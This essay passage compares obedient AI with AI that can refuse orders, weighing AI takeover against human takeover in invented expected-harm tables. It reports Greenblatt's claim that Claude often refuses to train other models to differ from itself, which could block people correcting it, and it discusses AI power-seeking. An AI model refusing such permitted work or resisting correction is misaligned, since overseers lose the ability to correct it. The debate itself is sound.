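An AI of the second kind restores some of the protection, but it needs values of its own, which could lead it to seek power. Greenblatt criticises Anthropic's document describing Claude's intended character because it gives Claude long-term aims, such as making the world better. The document forbids helping with power grabs or an AI takeover, but he fears that Claude could absorb the aims more deeply than the prohibitions. He also reports that Claude often refuses to train other models to have properties different from its own. In a largely automated company, such refusals could prevent people from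 correcting a system they had come to distrust.

On balance, he prefers systems closer to the lawyer. He isn't sure that the contractor would stop a coup, since a powerful government could order the developer to remove whatever got in its way. The AI would then refuse only ordinary users. Forethought's answer is to have others protect the limits too, such as legislatures, independent auditors and competing suppliers. A narrow rule against helping with coups also requires much less of an AI than a general wish to improve the world, and may be less likely to make it seek power.

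### Weighting takeovers by how bad they are

Suppose a government must choose between these two kinds of AI for its armed forces. The obedient kind makes a human takeover more likely, and the kind that can refuse makes an AI takeover more likely. To compare them, let a harm of 0 mean a good future and a harm of 1 mean a future with nothing of value. All the numbers are invented.

| Military AI | AI takes over | A person takes over | Total chance | Expected harm if AI rule is worse | Expected harm if human rule is worse |
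|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the head of state | 5% | 10% | 15% | 0.095 | 0.110 |
| Can refuse orders | 11% | 2% | 13% | 0.109 | 0.082 |

On probability alone, the system that can refuse is better, with a total risk of 13% compared with 15% for the obedient system. In the fifth column, AI rule has a harm of 0.9 and human rule has a harm of 0.5. The obedient system is then better, with an expected harm of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.095, compared with 0.109 for the system that can refuse. The last column uses 0.6 for AI rule and 0.8 for human rule, as someone who agreed with Davidson might, and the system that can refuse is clearly better again.

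With these probabilities, the two choices are equally good when a human takeover is exactly three quarters as bad as an AI takeover. The government therefore only needs to know whether a human takeover is at least that bad. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is somewhat worse could still choose the system that can refuse.

Rare but terrible rulers can change the answer too. Suppose that 19 out of 20 human rulers would cause a harm of 0.5, but the twentieth is a fanatic who creates so much suffering that the harm is 5, far worse than an empty universe. The average is then 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.725. If AI rule has a harm of 0.9, human rule is about 81% as bad on average, which is enough to favour the system that can refuse, even though the typical human ruler is still much better than the AI. Davidson's remarks about sadism could therefore matter more than everything he writes about average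 niceness, though an AI trained by a fanatic could be just as cruel.

The harm of 0 also assumes that the world does well if nobody takes over, which is far from certain. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* multiplies each of its two authors' guesses about avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, empowering people with good enough values, and reasoning well about what to do with the future. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 and AI never takes over, one author's estimate is 21% of the value of a near-best future and the other's is about 4%. The calculation treats rule by fewer than 20 people as losing almost all of that value, so it implies that a human takeover would be well over three quarters as bad as an AI takeover. Both authors consider their simplifying assumptions too strong.

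Averages over all possible AI rulers may also mislead someone deciding whether to work on alignment. One of Davidson's readers noted that such work changes the outcome mainly in worlds where alignment only just fails or only just succeeds. An AI whose alignment only just failed would probably keep some human values. Preventing its takeover would then do less good than the average suggests, and could even do harm if a tyrant ended up controlling the corrected system.
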